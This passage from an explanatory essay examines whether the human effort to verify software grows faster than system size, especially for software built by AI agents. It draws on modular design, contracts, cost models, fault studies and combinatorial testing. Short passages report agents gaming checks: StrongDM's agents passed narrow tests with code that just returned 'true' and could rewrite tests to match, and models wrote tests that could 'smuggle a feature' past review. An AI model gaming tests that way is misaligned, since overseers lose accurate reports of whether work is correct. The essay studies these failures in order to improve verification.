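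Liang's assumption that people must inspect a fixed fraction of the output is also doubtful, because how much they must inspect depends on the standard they want to meet. A random sample of 1,000 decisions is enough to estimate an error rate near 1% to within about 0.6 percentage points, whether the system contains a hundred thousand decisions or ten million. People can therefore use sampling to check that the error rate is acceptable without doing more work as the system grows. Sampling can't find errors outside the sample, so it is less useful when a single error could be disastrous.

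An agent that learns during a task could reduce the effort of specification. If the chance ν that a decision is novel falls as 1/t, where t is the decision's place in the sequence, a person has to settle about 5 of the first 100 decisions and only about 10 of the first 10,000. Liang considers such learning the most likely way for the model to fail, but wrote in March 2026 that no current system learned this way. If ν fell more slowly, effort would grow with an exponent between 0 and 1, so the model's strict choice between linear effort and none holds only if ν stays constant.

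Dependence between decisions works in the opposite direction. If the reviewer has to consider how each new decision affects earlier ones, checking decision number i might cost i^γ, where γ (gamma) measures how quickly the burden grows. The total is then:

1^γ + 2^γ + … + E^γ ≈ E^(1+γ) / (1 + γ)

At γ = 0, every check takes the same effort and b is 1. At γ = 1, each decision has to be compared with all the earlier ones, and b is 2 because the number of pairs grows as the square of the number of decisions. Even a small γ matters in a large system: at 0.2, the 10,000th decision takes 6.3 times as long to check as the first. Liang doesn't consider values of γ above 0, so the linear result assumes away the interactions that the pessimistic argument depends on. Only measurements of γ in real projects could decide between the two arguments.

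In Liang's model of teams, each pair of people has to spend time coordinating and combining their agents' output. Total effort still grows linearly with the task because Liang chooses the team size that finishes the work soonest, and that size grows only with the square root of the task. With the most capable agents in the model, the fastest team has 18 people for 5,000 decisions and 26 for 10,000. If a manager instead doubled the team to about 37 when the task doubled, total effort would rise 2.7 times, giving an exponent b of 1.4.

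### A verification gap without superlinear growth

Reviewers can fall behind even when effort grows linearly. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, gives this backlog as one reason to replace human reviewers with agents.

Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu apply similar reasoning to the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They rank tasks from 0, the easiest to automate, to 1, the hardest, and compare two costs for task i:

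cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × t / S

K combines computing power with reusable knowledge, w is the reviewer's wage, S is the reviewer's experience, and t is how long an error takes to show. A compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, reveals some errors in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to fail. Firms automate a task when automation costs less than human labour, and can afford to verify it when verification costs less than their budget for it.

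Suppose agents can cheaply do 30% of all tasks, and people can afford to verify 40%. In the model, doubling K raises the first share to 60% and leaves the second at 40%. At least 20% of all tasks are then cheap to automate but too expensive to check, although no task has become harder to verify. Competition encourages firms to automate these tasks anyway, because each firm keeps the savings while others bear part of the loss when something fails.

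Catalini, Hui and Wu also expect changes in human expertise to widen the gap. People learn to judge work partly by doing routine work themselves. In a simplified version of the model, if agents take over half of that work and no other training replaces it, experience eventually halves and every task takes twice as much effort to verify. That would raise the coefficient a and leave b unchanged. Experts' corrections also become training data, which makes further automation cheaper. The paper cites a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This is consistent with people doing less routine work, but doesn't show that reviewers are becoming less capable.

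Proposals for reducing verification effort include tools that condense an agent's behaviour into signals an expert can read quickly, and tamper-evident records of which models and data produced a result. Simulated practice could replace some of the experience that junior workers lose. Developers could also design agents to fall back on cautious behaviour where oversight is weak. Liability and insurance rules would make firms bear more of the cost of failures, giving them a reason to spend more on checking.

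The paper also suggests setting a fixed ceiling on the expected amount of harmful unverified work and adding agents only within that limit. If the share of unverified work that goes wrong stays the same, the ceiling also limits the total amount of unverified work. A firm that verifies 80 of its 100 units of work leaves 20 unverified. To double its output without raising that number, it has to verify 180 of 200 units, 2.25 times as many as before. Even if every unit takes the same time to check, verification effort grows faster than output, with a b of about 1.2 for that doubling. The exponent moves back towards 1 as the firm gets closer to verifying everything.

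## The case that good structure and automatic checks contain the growth

A system's designer decides which components can affect each other, and a computer can repeat most checks without anyone watching. Many software engineers would therefore reject the pair count's assumption that any component can affect any other, and the assumption in Liang's model that a person has to inspect a fixed share of the output. They would see verification effort that grows faster than the system as a sign of bad design. In a well-structured system, engineers would check each new component only against a few neighbours, and human effort would grow in proportion to the system or more slowly.

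### Hiding decisions inside modules

David Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, made the case for good structure by dividing one small program into modules in two ways. A module here is a part of the program that one programmer or group can be responsible for. The program indexes lines of text. It forms every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, then lists all the rotations alphabetically.

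The first division follows the order of the work: one module reads the lines, another rotates them, and others sort, print and coordinate. Nearly all of them depend on how the computer's memory stores the text. In the second division, each module hides one design decision from the rest. Only the line-storage module depends on how memory stores the text, and the other modules call it to get, say, the third character of the second word of line 10. Parnas called this criterion information hiding. The calls that a module accepts make up its interface.

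Parnas then went through five changes that somebody might want to make:

| Change | Modules affected when modules follow the order of work | Modules affected when each module hides a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | 1 | 1 |
| Whether all lines stay in memory | all 5 | 1 |
| How memory packs the characters | all 5 | 1 |
| How the program stores the rotations | 3 | 1 |
| When the program sorts them | at least 2 | 1 |

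A reviewer who approves a new way of packing characters has to reconsider the whole program in the first version and one module in the second. This difference can change the exponent b. Suppose the number of changes grows in proportion to the number of modules. Doubling the program then quadruples the checks if each change affects every module (b = 2), but only doubles them if each change affects one module (b = 1).

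Parnas also noted that the two versions could produce identical running code. Two programs can therefore have the same size and behaviour yet need very different amounts of checking. But the example only illustrates the effect, because a good programmer could write the index program in a week or two, and Parnas called it a "subjective judgment" that people could understand the second version one module at a time. Having modules is also not enough, since Parnas observed that the systems people most often cited as problem cases were already highly modular.

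### Limiting the connections

Information hiding limits how much each component depends on the internal details of its neighbours. A designer can also limit how many neighbours each component has, either by setting a maximum, such as four, or by dividing the components into groups. If there are ten teams of five components, every component connects to all the others in its team, and only the team leads connect across teams, the system has 100 connections within teams and 45 between leads, or 145 in all.

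| Components | Every pair connects | Four neighbours each | Teams of five, all leads connect | Teams of five, leads also in groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,225 | 100 | 145 | 121 |
| 500 | 124,750 | 1,000 | 5,950 | 1,246 |

At 50 components, the design with teams looks almost as good as the one with four neighbours. At 500 it has six times as many connections, because its 100 leads form 4,950 pairs among themselves. Over that range, the number of connections grows with an exponent of about 1.6. The designer can bring the exponent back to about 1 by grouping the leads into fives, then grouping the leads of those groups in the same way. If the designer stopped at one layer, superlinear growth would return as the system grew, much as ThinkNimble predicts, but the designer could add another layer each time. However, a lead near the top then represents more than a hundred components,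 and its interface may not stay simple.

Interfaces also hide less than their designers intend. Hyrum's law, named after the software engineer Hyrum Wright, holds that once an interface has enough users, each behaviour that users can observe will have somebody depending on it, whatever the documentation promises. Parnas specified the order in which his rotation module lists the rotations, and later called this a design error because it ruled out better ways of writing the module. Leaving the order out of the specification might not have helped. If the module always returned the rotations in the same order, some programmer would eventually write code that relied on it, and an otherwise harmless change to the module would break that code.

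These accidental dependencies make changes harder to check, especially in components with many users. Engineers can expose some of them by varying behaviour that the interface doesn't guarantee, for example by shuffling the order during tests, but this works only for behaviour that somebody thought to vary. Even with Hyrum's law, engineers don't have to check all 1,225 pairs, because code can depend only on behaviour it can observe, and most components in a well-divided system never use each other.

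### Proving the parts separately

Even a component with four neighbours can depend on distant ones, because its neighbours have neighbours of their own. Engineers can break this chain with contracts. A contract states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if the assumption holds. Assume-guarantee reasoning uses contracts to prove something about a whole system from separate proofs about its parts:

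1. If assumption A holds, component M₁ satisfies property P.
2. Component M₂ always satisfies A.
3. Therefore M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P.

Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008), in *Learning to divide and conquer*, illustrate the rule with a communication channel. The input part accepts an item, sends it on and waits for an acknowledgement. The output part receives the item, delivers it and acknowledges it. The property to check is that inputs and outputs alternate, starting with an input.

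Their tool finds the assumption by trial and error. Its first assumption allowed the output part to acknowledge an item before delivering it. A model checker found a violation in which the input part received an early acknowledgement and accepted a second item while the first was still undelivered. The tool then tightened the assumption so that the output part delivers only after receiving an item and acknowledges only after delivering it. The input part satisfies the property under this assumption. The checker then confirmed that the output part always behaves as assumed, which completed the proof.

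The checker never had to combine the full descriptions of both parts. That saves little here because each part has only three states, but the saving grows quickly in larger systems. Suppose 50 components of ten states each form a chain, and ten states are enough to describe each contract. Each check then covers at most 1,000 joint states, so all 50 checks cover at most 50,000, while the whole system could have 10^50. If an engineer later replaces one component, only the checks that involve its contract have to run again.

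The method works only if each component meets its guarantees and the contracts cover every way the components affect each other. If two agents also write to a shared file that isn't in any contract, the proof doesn't cover how they affect each other through that file.

Circular assumptions need care. Suppose a warehouse agent guarantees to release the goods once the payment agent has paid, and the payment agent guarantees to pay once the goods are released. Both can keep their contracts by waiting forever, so the contracts don't ensure that the customer gets the goods. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010), in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods*, describe a safe pattern in which each component's guarantee at any moment depends only on the other having kept its guarantee at all earlier moments, so neither can be the first to fail. Namjoshi and Trefler also prove that contracts need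 to mention only what components share at their interfaces, which fits well with information hiding.

Finding the contracts takes the most effort. In *You assume, we guarantee*, Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) applied the method to large problems and found that success depended critically on building suitable simplified models of the components. Păsăreanu and colleagues automated this step and tested it on several systems, including a model of flight software for NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers. In that model, an arbiter allocates resources among several competing users, and the property to be checked is that the rover never drives and communicates at the same time.

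| Users | Time to check the whole system at once | Time to check it part by part |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| 3 | 0.1 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| 4 | 1.5 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 5 | 28 seconds | 35 seconds |
| 6 | ran out of memory | 92 seconds |

Checking the parts separately was slower than checking the whole system until the whole became too large to check. The time to check the parts still rose steeply, by a factor of about 19 as the number of users doubled from three to six, which corresponds to a b of more than 4. One likely reason is that every user connects to the same arbiter, so the arbiter's connections grow with the system. In other cases, checking the parts separately gave no advantage even at the largest size tested. On a model of a petrol station with five customers, checking the parts took 47 seconds and checking the whole took less than one second.

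*Breaking up is hard to do* (2008) reports more discouraging results from experiments that split a set of systems into two parts in every possible way, using two different checkers. Assume-guarantee reasoning handled larger systems than a check of the whole in only a few cases, and then only a few sizes larger. Defenders of modular design could fairly reply that these experiments divided existing models instead of designing them around small contracts from the start. But then the saving in verification effort depends on doing that design work well and continuing to do it.

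### Contracts for AI agents

A contract can contain the growth of verification effort in a multi-agent system only if it is precise enough to check. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) presents contracts about an agent's tool calls, the requests it makes to other software. One example contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information and guarantees that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. A program can check the assumption and the guarantee against the record of tool calls, but it has no comparable way to check a contract that tells the agent to treat customers fairly.

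Engineers could ask a language model to judge such contracts, but errors can pass from one component to the next. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) had models check programs for memory errors piece by piece, using plain-language summaries of each piece. If a summary leaves out a condition, every later judgement that relies on that summary may be wrong. On one set of 1,711 test cases, this method reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong verdicts from 153 to 96, but increased those of a smaller model, Qwen3.5 27B, from 107 to 168.

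Dantas and colleagues still list contracts between agents as a direction for research. They also see translating ordinary requirements into formal specifications as the field's bottleneck. The case for contracts in multi-agent systems therefore rests mostly on the success of contracts elsewhere.

### Letting computers repeat the checks

Good structure limits how many checks a system needs, and automating those checks reduces the time people spend on them. Once engineers have written a test, a computer can run it after every change using only computing time. Human effort then depends on how many new tests the system needs and how many failures somebody has to investigate.

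In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (2026), software engineer Dan Luu describes an extreme version of this approach at Centaur, the chip designer where he spent the first decade of his career. When Luu left in 2013, Centaur had about 20 designers, 20 test engineers and 1,000 machines that ran tests around the clock. Engineers wrote almost no tests by hand and did not review code by default. About 80% of the machines generated and ran new random tests, while the rest reran tests that had found bugs before. One or two engineers sorted through the failures. The company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year.

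This level of quality took a lot of testing, which Luu estimates at about 55% of the company's effort. Testing also took a lot of computation. The full set of old tests needed three months to run, so engineers ran a ten-minute selection before each change. Luu gives no figures for how effort grew as the chips became more complex, so we can't determine b from Centaur's record, but it shows that a company can achieve very high quality without having a person read each change.

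Luu thinks the same approach suits agent-built software, because agents can produce far more code than people can review. But he finds that language models write poor tests unless an expert directs them. Em Chu, a compiler engineer whom Luu quotes, calls them "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". Random-test generators written by models often find real bugs within minutes, yet miss basic cases. Luu hasn't found a way to keep the process improving without outside feedback, such as occasional human input or user complaints.

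*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team at the security-software company StrongDM that has gone further by forbidding people to write or review code. Early on, its agents passed narrow tests by writing code that just returned "true". The team responded with scenarios, which describe how a user would work through a whole task. It often stores them outside the codebase so that agents can't rewrite them to match the code. A language model judges the results, and the team then estimates what share of all runs would satisfy the user.

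To run these scenarios, StrongDM built imitations of six outside services its software depends on, including Slack and Google Docs. It can run thousands of scenarios an hour, and StrongDM's *Techniques* adds that engineers can replay them under identical conditions. McCarthy suggests that teams spend at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI, or about $250,000 over 250 working days. The approach therefore replaces a lot of human effort with a lot of computation.

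Because scenarios are a sample, a team can use them to estimate a failure rate without doing more work as the program grows, but only if the scenarios resemble real use and the judge is reliable. New features need new scenarios, and testing features together requires even more, although combinatorial testing can cover many pairs of features in one run.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the models that judge the software may share blind spots with the models that wrote it. This matters more for StrongDM than for most companies, because an attacker will look for behaviour that ordinary scenarios leave out. McCarthy gives no figures for faults that reached customers. ThinkNimble Research interprets StrongDM's method as another way to push the verification barrier back. StrongDM's account fits both that view and the view that the barrier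 doesn't exist, because the system is young and the account doesn't record how many hours people spent as the system grew.

### Proofs written by AI

A proof can cover inputs that no scenario contains. Until recently, few companies could afford one, and for most software the bugs would have cost less than the proof. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a day of work per line of code.

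Kleppmann predicts that AI will make formal verification mainstream by writing the proofs. Language models suit this task because a proof checker, itself a small verified program, rejects any invalid proof and the agent tries again. An agent may get away with cheating on a test, but getting a false proof past a sound checker is nearly impossible. People would then no more need to read the code than they now need to read a compiler's output.

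The cost of proofs has already fallen sharply. In *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 completed 94% of 849 proof tasks from software projects written in Rust, at an average cost of about $14 each. On 460 harder tasks that came without ready-made intermediate results, it completed 87% at about $52 each. These figures measure the cost of individual proofs, but not how the cost grows with the size of the system.

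Some guarantees don't need a new proof for each program. A talk by an engineer at Amazon Web Services, *It's time to be right*, recommends tools that rule out whole classes of defects, such as Cedar, a language for writing access rules. Rust rules out many memory errors. Once a team has adopted such a language, the human effort needed to prevent those errors hardly grows with the program.

### Choosing the right specification

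People still have to decide what the software should do, even when verification is automated. Kleppmann accepts this, but argues that writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand. However, a correct proof may establish very little if the specification is too weak. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification says only that the result must not be negative, a program that always returns 0 passes verification, even though it should return 7 for the list 5, 3, 7.

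Vempaty and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an existing method for generating verified code. The checker accepted 99.1% of its solutions to a standard set of programming problems. But 94.7% of the accepted solutions stated no guarantee about their result, so the checker had confirmed only more basic properties, such as that the program would finish. Only 1.9% tied their guarantee to a definition in the separate specification. Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own method, which requires that link. Of the solutions that passed, 11% on one set of problems and 15% on another failed hidden tests. Some of those failures may have had other causes, but an incomplete specification is an obvious possible cause.

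The human effort needed to write a specification depends on the kind of rule. "Never delete a customer's file without confirmation" can stay the same however large the program becomes. Rules about individual features usually grow with the number of features, and rules about combinations of features can grow faster. If a shop offers bundle discounts, gift cards and partial refunds, somebody has to decide what a customer receives after using a gift card to buy a discounted bundle and returning one item from it. Somebody would still have to decide this if the code had better modules and a proof checker. Superlinear growth is a design failure when the interactions come from the way engineers arranged the code, but if they come from what customers want the product to do, the company can avoid them only by offering a simpler product.

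## Effort and defects against size in conventional software

Companies recorded the size and cost of their software projects for decades before AI agents began writing code. Most of these records give only a project's total effort and don't separate out verification, but they allow a first test of how fast effort grows with size.

### The COCOMO II exponent

In the cost model COCOMO II, the exponent depends on the conditions a project works under. The USC Center for Software Engineering calibrated the model on 161 projects:

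person-months = 2.94 × (thousands of lines of code)^b × effort multipliers

b = 0.91 + 0.01 × (sum of five scale factors)

The effort multipliers, which cover conditions such as the reliability a customer requires, all equal 1 for an average project. The five scale factors measure how familiar the kind of product is, how flexible its requirements are, how fully the team settles the architecture and main risks early, how well everyone involved cooperates, and how mature the company's methods are. Each scale factor is zero at its best rating, and together they add up to 31.6 at their worst.

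| Ratings on all five factors | b | Effort when size grows tenfold | Effort per line after tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.91 | 8.1 times | 0.8 times |
| Middle | 1.10 | 12.6 times | 1.3 times |
| Worst | 1.23 | 16.8 times | 1.7 times |

The manual gives two main reasons for exponents above 1. Larger teams spend more time communicating, and each part of a larger product needs extra work to design, integrate and test its interfaces with the rest. Exponents below 1 are possible but hard to achieve.

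Managers can control architecture, cooperation and methods, which together account for about 0.20 of the 0.32 difference between the best and worst exponents. Architecture and early work on risks account for 0.07. If a project with the worst rating on every factor improved only this one to the best rating, a tenfold larger program would take about 14 times the effort instead of 17. This modestly supports the claim that good structure limits the growth in effort, although the rating measures how well a team plans, not how modular its code is.

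The model's ratings can only produce values of b from 0.91 to 1.23, so that range doesn't prove that real projects never exceed it. For maintenance, the model applies the exponent to the lines a team changes, not to the whole system, and then adjusts for how hard the code is to understand and how unfamiliar the programmers are with it. It therefore assumes that a 1,000-line change takes the same effort in a codebase of 50,000 lines as in one of five million, if both are equally easy to understand and equally familiar to the programmers. This is a strong assumption, and people who expect verification effort to grow faster than complexity would dispute it.

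### Jones's rules of thumb

Lines of code are a questionable measure of size, because a wordy programmer or language makes a program look larger. In *Software Quality Metrics*, Capers Jones (2012) calls them a bad metric and recommends function points, which measure what a program does for its users. An analyst counts the program's inputs, outputs, inquiries, internal files and files shared with other systems, and weights each by its complexity. For example, a program with four average inputs (4 points each), two average outputs (5 each), one average inquiry (4) and two average internal files (10 each) has 50 function points. That program would take about 2,650 lines of Java or 6,400 lines of C, by the conversion rates in the COCOMO II manual.

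Lecture slides from the University of Zurich give two of Jones's rules for estimating from this count:

test cases = function points^1.2

defect potential = function points^1.25

The first rule covers all test cases, from unit testing to system testing. Defect potential includes errors in requirements, design, code and user documentation, plus bad fixes, which are repairs that introduce new faults. A program of 1,000 function points would have about 4,000 test cases and 5,600 defects. One of 10,000 would have about 63,000 test cases and 100,000 defects, which is slightly more defects per test case.

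These rules are much less reliable than their decimals suggest. Both have a coefficient of exactly 1 and a round exponent, which are easy to use but unlikely to come from a fit to data. In *Estimating Software Costs*, Jones calls rules of thumb the most widely used way of estimating by hand but "far from the most accurate". Jones also complains that most companies don't measure what they spend on repairing defects, so few could check the rules against their own records. Even an accurate count of test cases wouldn't measure human effort, since a computer can rerun most tests by itself.

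### Why researchers disagree about economies of scale

A project has economies of scale if larger projects take less effort per unit of size (the exponent b is below 1), and diseconomies if they take more (b is above 1). The Shape of Code's *Uncertainty in data causes inconsistent models to be fitted* (2016) calls fitting this power law "something of a rite of passage" for researchers in software costs. Their results conflict: *Interpretation problems related to the use of regression models* (Jørgensen and Kitchenham, 2012) cites a survey of twelve studies with exponents from 0.66 to 1.49. A program ten times larger would take less than five times the effort at the lowest exponent and about 31 times at the highest. Eight of the twelve exponents were below 1, yet most software professionals seem to believe in diseconomies.

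Some of the conflict could be real. *Scale Economies in New Software Development* (Banker and Kemerer, 1989) reconciled the two views with a model in which small projects have economies of scale and large ones have diseconomies. Suppose every project needs 10 person-months to set up its tools and standards, plus S^1.2 person-months for S thousand lines of code. Going from 5,000 lines to 10,000 raises the total from about 17 person-months to 26, which gives a b of 0.6. Going from 500,000 to a million gives a b of almost 1.2, because the set-up work is then a tiny share of the total. Effort per line of code is lowest at about 26,000 lines. A single regression line fitted to projects of all sizes would hide both effects.

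Kitchenham (2002), in *The question of scale economies in software*, asked why researchers could not agree on whether software development has economies or diseconomies of scale. Comstock, Jiang and Davies (2011), in *Economies and diseconomies of scale in software development*, still found no consensus. Jørgensen and Kitchenham later argued that much of the disagreement comes from the statistics.

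One problem is error in measuring size. When two people count the function points in the same program, their totals typically differ by about 12%. Overestimating a project's size makes its effort look low for its size, and underestimating it makes the effort look high. Both errors flatten the fitted line and lower b.

Jørgensen and Kitchenham demonstrated this by simulating 3,000 projects in which effort was exactly proportional to size, then adding random errors of about 10% to both measurements. The usual fit, which predicts effort from size, gave a b of 0.80. Predicting size from effort instead implied a b of 1.25. The same data therefore showed economies of scale in one fit and diseconomies in the other, although the true exponent was 1. The simulated projects differed in size by at most a factor of two, and errors matter less when sizes vary more. But the same pattern appeared in ten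 real data sets, where the usual fit never showed significant diseconomies and the reversed fit never showed significant economies.

The choice of projects can also lower b. When the researchers removed the quarter of simulated projects that took the least effort, b fell from about 0.8 to 0.55. Small projects stayed in the sample only if they had taken unusually long, which made small projects in general seem to take more effort than they do. Real data sets have similar gaps. One left out all changes that took less than 200 hours. Studying only the pull requests that took more than an hour to review would introduce the same bias.

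Estimates of b also depend on which other differences between projects the analysis includes. In one real data set, b fell from 0.94 to 0.71 when the analysis included project duration as well as size. Jørgensen and Kitchenham strongly advise researchers not to treat b from such fits as evidence about economies of scale. They recommend controlled experiments, or detailed comparisons of how small and large projects divide their effort among activities.

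### Faults inside modules

Fault records are a closer measure of verification than total effort is, but the number of known faults depends on how hard people looked for them. Fenton and Ohlsson (2000), in *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*, studied two releases of a commercial telephone-switching system. In the first release, the 20% of modules with the most pre-release faults contained 60% of those faults but only 30% of the code. Faults found after release were even more concentrated, with 10% of the modules containing all of them in one release and 80% in the other.

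However, the faults found before release were mostly in different modules from those found after it. In the two releases, 93% and 77% of the faults found before release were in modules where none were found afterwards. *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics*, a 1999 summary of these results, concludes that many faults before release are more likely a sign of extensive testing than of poor code.

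Later studies contradict this. *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić, 2013) examined five releases of another telecommunications system. Modules with no faults after release contained only 2% to 26% of the faults found before release, and an earlier replication had found 13% to 36%. In these systems, modules with more faults in testing also tended to have more after release. Differences in testing effort might explain the conflict, but none of the three studies accounted for them.

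Size was a poor guide to which modules had faults. In the five releases that Galinac Grbac and colleagues studied, the correlation between a module's length and its number of faults ranged from 0.06 to 0.37. A team could save a lot of effort by focusing its checks on the fifth of modules with the most faults, but it would need a better predictor than length to find them. The original study found that a standard measure of a module's internal complexity did no better. It found weak support for measures based on how many signals a module exchanges with others, which suggests that connections between modules matter.

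In *Theory of relative defect proneness*, Koru, El Emam and colleagues (2008) followed ten office programs over almost eight years. For each class, a unit of code that groups related data and operations, they recorded its size at every change and whether the change fixed a defect. In all ten programs, the rate of defect fixes rose more slowly than size. The rate was proportional to size raised to a power between 0.41 and 0.84, depending on the program, so a class twice as long had between 1.3 and 1.8 times the rate of fixes. Small classes therefore had more defects per line, and Koru and colleagues recommend inspecting them first when time is short.

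This method avoids a mistake in some earlier studies, which plotted faults per line against the number of lines. If a 10-line module and a 1,000-line module each have one fault, the small one has a hundred times as many faults per line. Such a plot can make small modules look more fault-prone even when faults are unrelated to size.

*Replicating and Re-evaluating the Theory of Relative Defect-Proneness* (Syer, Nagappan and colleagues, 2014) reproduced the results for the office programs. But in four larger projects, including the browsers Chrome and Firefox, Syer and colleagues found that the simple power law did not hold over the full range of file sizes. They also point out that the original data record when developers fixed a defect, not when they introduced it.

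### From modules to whole systems

Faults can grow in proportion to a system's size even if the exponent for modules is below 1, because systems can grow by adding modules instead of lengthening existing ones. If the average module stays the same length, a system with ten times as many modules has ten times as many faults.

Splitting the same code into smaller modules might add faults. With an exponent of 0.6, ten classes of 100 lines would together need about 2.5 times as many fixes as one class of 1,000 lines. A likely reason is that splitting moves some of the code's difficulty into the connections between classes, because each new class needs an interface that other code can use wrongly. Koru and colleagues' results can't confirm that splitting adds faults, because they compare different classes rather than the same code before and after a split. Small classes may need more fixes per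 line because they do harder jobs.

If connections cause faults, Jones's rule and the module data can both be right. When a system grows tenfold, the rule predicts 18 times as many defects, while faults inside modules of constant length would grow only tenfold. The extra defects could come from connections, including faults that occur only when several conditions hold at once, or from the errors in requirements and design that Jones also counts. This means that smaller modules help only if their interfaces stay simple and few.

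Measurements of whole systems are too rough to test Jones's rule, which predicts that a system ten times larger has only 1.8 times as many defects per function point. Galinac Grbac and colleagues found that faults per line were of the same order of magnitude across releases and settings, but a 1.8-fold difference would be easy to miss at that precision.

### Total effort as a proxy for verification effort

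Given the problems with fitting b, COCOMO II's range of 0.91 to 1.23 is a reasonable working estimate for the total effort of conventional projects. Verification could still grow faster than the rest of the work. The manual includes a provisional breakdown of effort for programs of 2,000 and 512,000 lines, taken from the 1981 version of the model, in which total effort has a b of 1.12. The change in each activity's share then gives its own exponent:

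| Activity | Share of effort at 2,000 lines | Share at 512,000 lines | Implied b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product design | 17% | 17% | 1.12 |
| Detailed design | 27% | 23% | 1.09 |
| Coding and unit testing | 37% | 29% | 1.08 |
| Integration and testing | 19% | 31% | 1.21 |

When the program becomes 256 times larger, total effort grows about 500 times, and effort on integration and testing grows about 810 times. Jørgensen and Kitchenham recommend this kind of comparison, and it supports the idea that the effort of checking components together grows faster than the effort of checking them separately. The exponent of 1.21 for integration and testing is close to Jones's 1.2 for test cases, but both figures are rough. Integration also includes work other than verification, and some verification takes place during the other activities.

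These figures do make quadratic growth unlikely for the checking that teams paid for. Suppose integration and testing started at 19% of the effort and grew with the square of program size (b = 2), while everything else grew in proportion to size. A program ten times as large would then take 27 times the total effort, giving an overall b of 1.43, well above COCOMO II's range.

However, the teams may have accepted lower assurance as their systems grew. COCOMO II treats required reliability as a multiplier, so it assumes higher reliability adds the same percentage to effort at every system size. That assumption is wrong if large systems are disproportionately hard to check.

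Development records also leave out much of the work caused by insufficient checking, because it is done after release. The COCOMO II manual adds 23% to the maintenance effort for programs built to the lowest reliability rating, compared with the middle one, because programmers later have to fix the faults left in them. Jones estimates that finding and fixing bugs accounts for almost half of what a company spends over 25 years on a system of about 10,000 function points. The exponent for verification at constant assurance could therefore be higher than 1.2, but development records can't show by how much.

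## Integration faults, test load and proof effort

A system of 50 components has about 10^15 possible groups of two or more, but engineers need to check the larger groups only if real faults involve them. Fault records give some idea of how often faults involve larger groups. Google's automated tests and the proofs of the seL4 operating-system kernel are two cases where engineers tried to check nearly everything and described how the work grew.

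### How many conditions a fault needs

An interaction fault appears only when two or more conditions hold at once. NASA (2012) gives the example of a device that failed only when its altitude adjustment was at 0 metres and its flow rate was also below 2.2 litres a minute.

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted the conditions behind 329 error reports from a large scientific data system at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. They compared the results with earlier studies of other software:

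| Software | Evidence | Conditions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 109 recalls | One or two in 97% of cases, never more than four |
| Mozilla browser and Apache web server | Bug reports | One or two in more than 70% of cases, never more than six |
| Planning software for the Deep Space 1 probe | Tests of all pairs of input values | One or two for over 80% of faults in the plans, but for only about half of engine and interface faults |
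| Functions in 15 commercial operating systems | Tests of single values | One for more than 80% of the errors found |

A single condition triggered most of the failures, and no failure that researchers fully traced required more than six conditions. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule.

If six is the limit, 50 components have about 18 million groups that could matter, instead of 10^15. The number of groups up to a fixed size follows a power law, so the exponential growth that ThinkNimble predicts would not occur. The exponent b could still be as high as 6 if engineers had to test every group separately.

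The evidence for a limit is indirect because Kuhn and colleagues counted input conditions, not components. The two counts can differ, since two conditions can interact inside one component and a single bad value can pass through ten. Also, only 109 of 342 medical recalls contained enough detail to count the conditions, and the failures that nobody could explain may have been the complicated ones. A fault that needs eight conditions to cause a failure might have gone unreported because those conditions never occurred together in use.

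Kuhn and colleagues found that failures in software still under development took more conditions to trigger than failures in released products, even though testing should remove the simple faults first. The kind of software may explain the difference, since the released products were medical devices and operating-system functions, while the software under development was a browser, a server and the Goddard system. None of these studies followed one system as it grew, which would be the best way to find out whether larger systems have faults that take more conditions to trigger.

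### Testing many combinations at once

Engineers don't have to test each combination separately, because a single test can include many of them. A covering array is a list of tests that includes every combination of values for any t settings. Here is one for an online shop with four on-off settings and t = 2:

| Test | Guest checkout | Discount code | Gift card | Foreign currency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
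| 1 | off | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on | on |
| 4 | on | on | off | on |
| 5 | on | on | on | off |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of "on" and "off". Five tests therefore catch every fault that depends on one or two of these settings, although the shop has 16 possible configurations.

The saving grows quickly with the number of settings. If a computer chooses each setting at random, a particular pair of values, such as "gift card on, discount code off", has a one-in-four chance of appearing in each test, so each new test covers about a quarter of the pairs still missing. The table gives the number of random tests after which fewer than one pair is missing on average.

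| On-off settings | Pairs of values to cover | Random tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 180 | 19 |
| 100 | 19,800 | 35 |
| 1,000 | about 2 million | 51 |

Multiplying the number of settings by ten multiplies the number of pairs by about 100 but adds only 16 tests. The number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of settings because each test covers a fixed share of the pairs not yet tested. A carefully designed array needs even fewer tests, six for ten settings.

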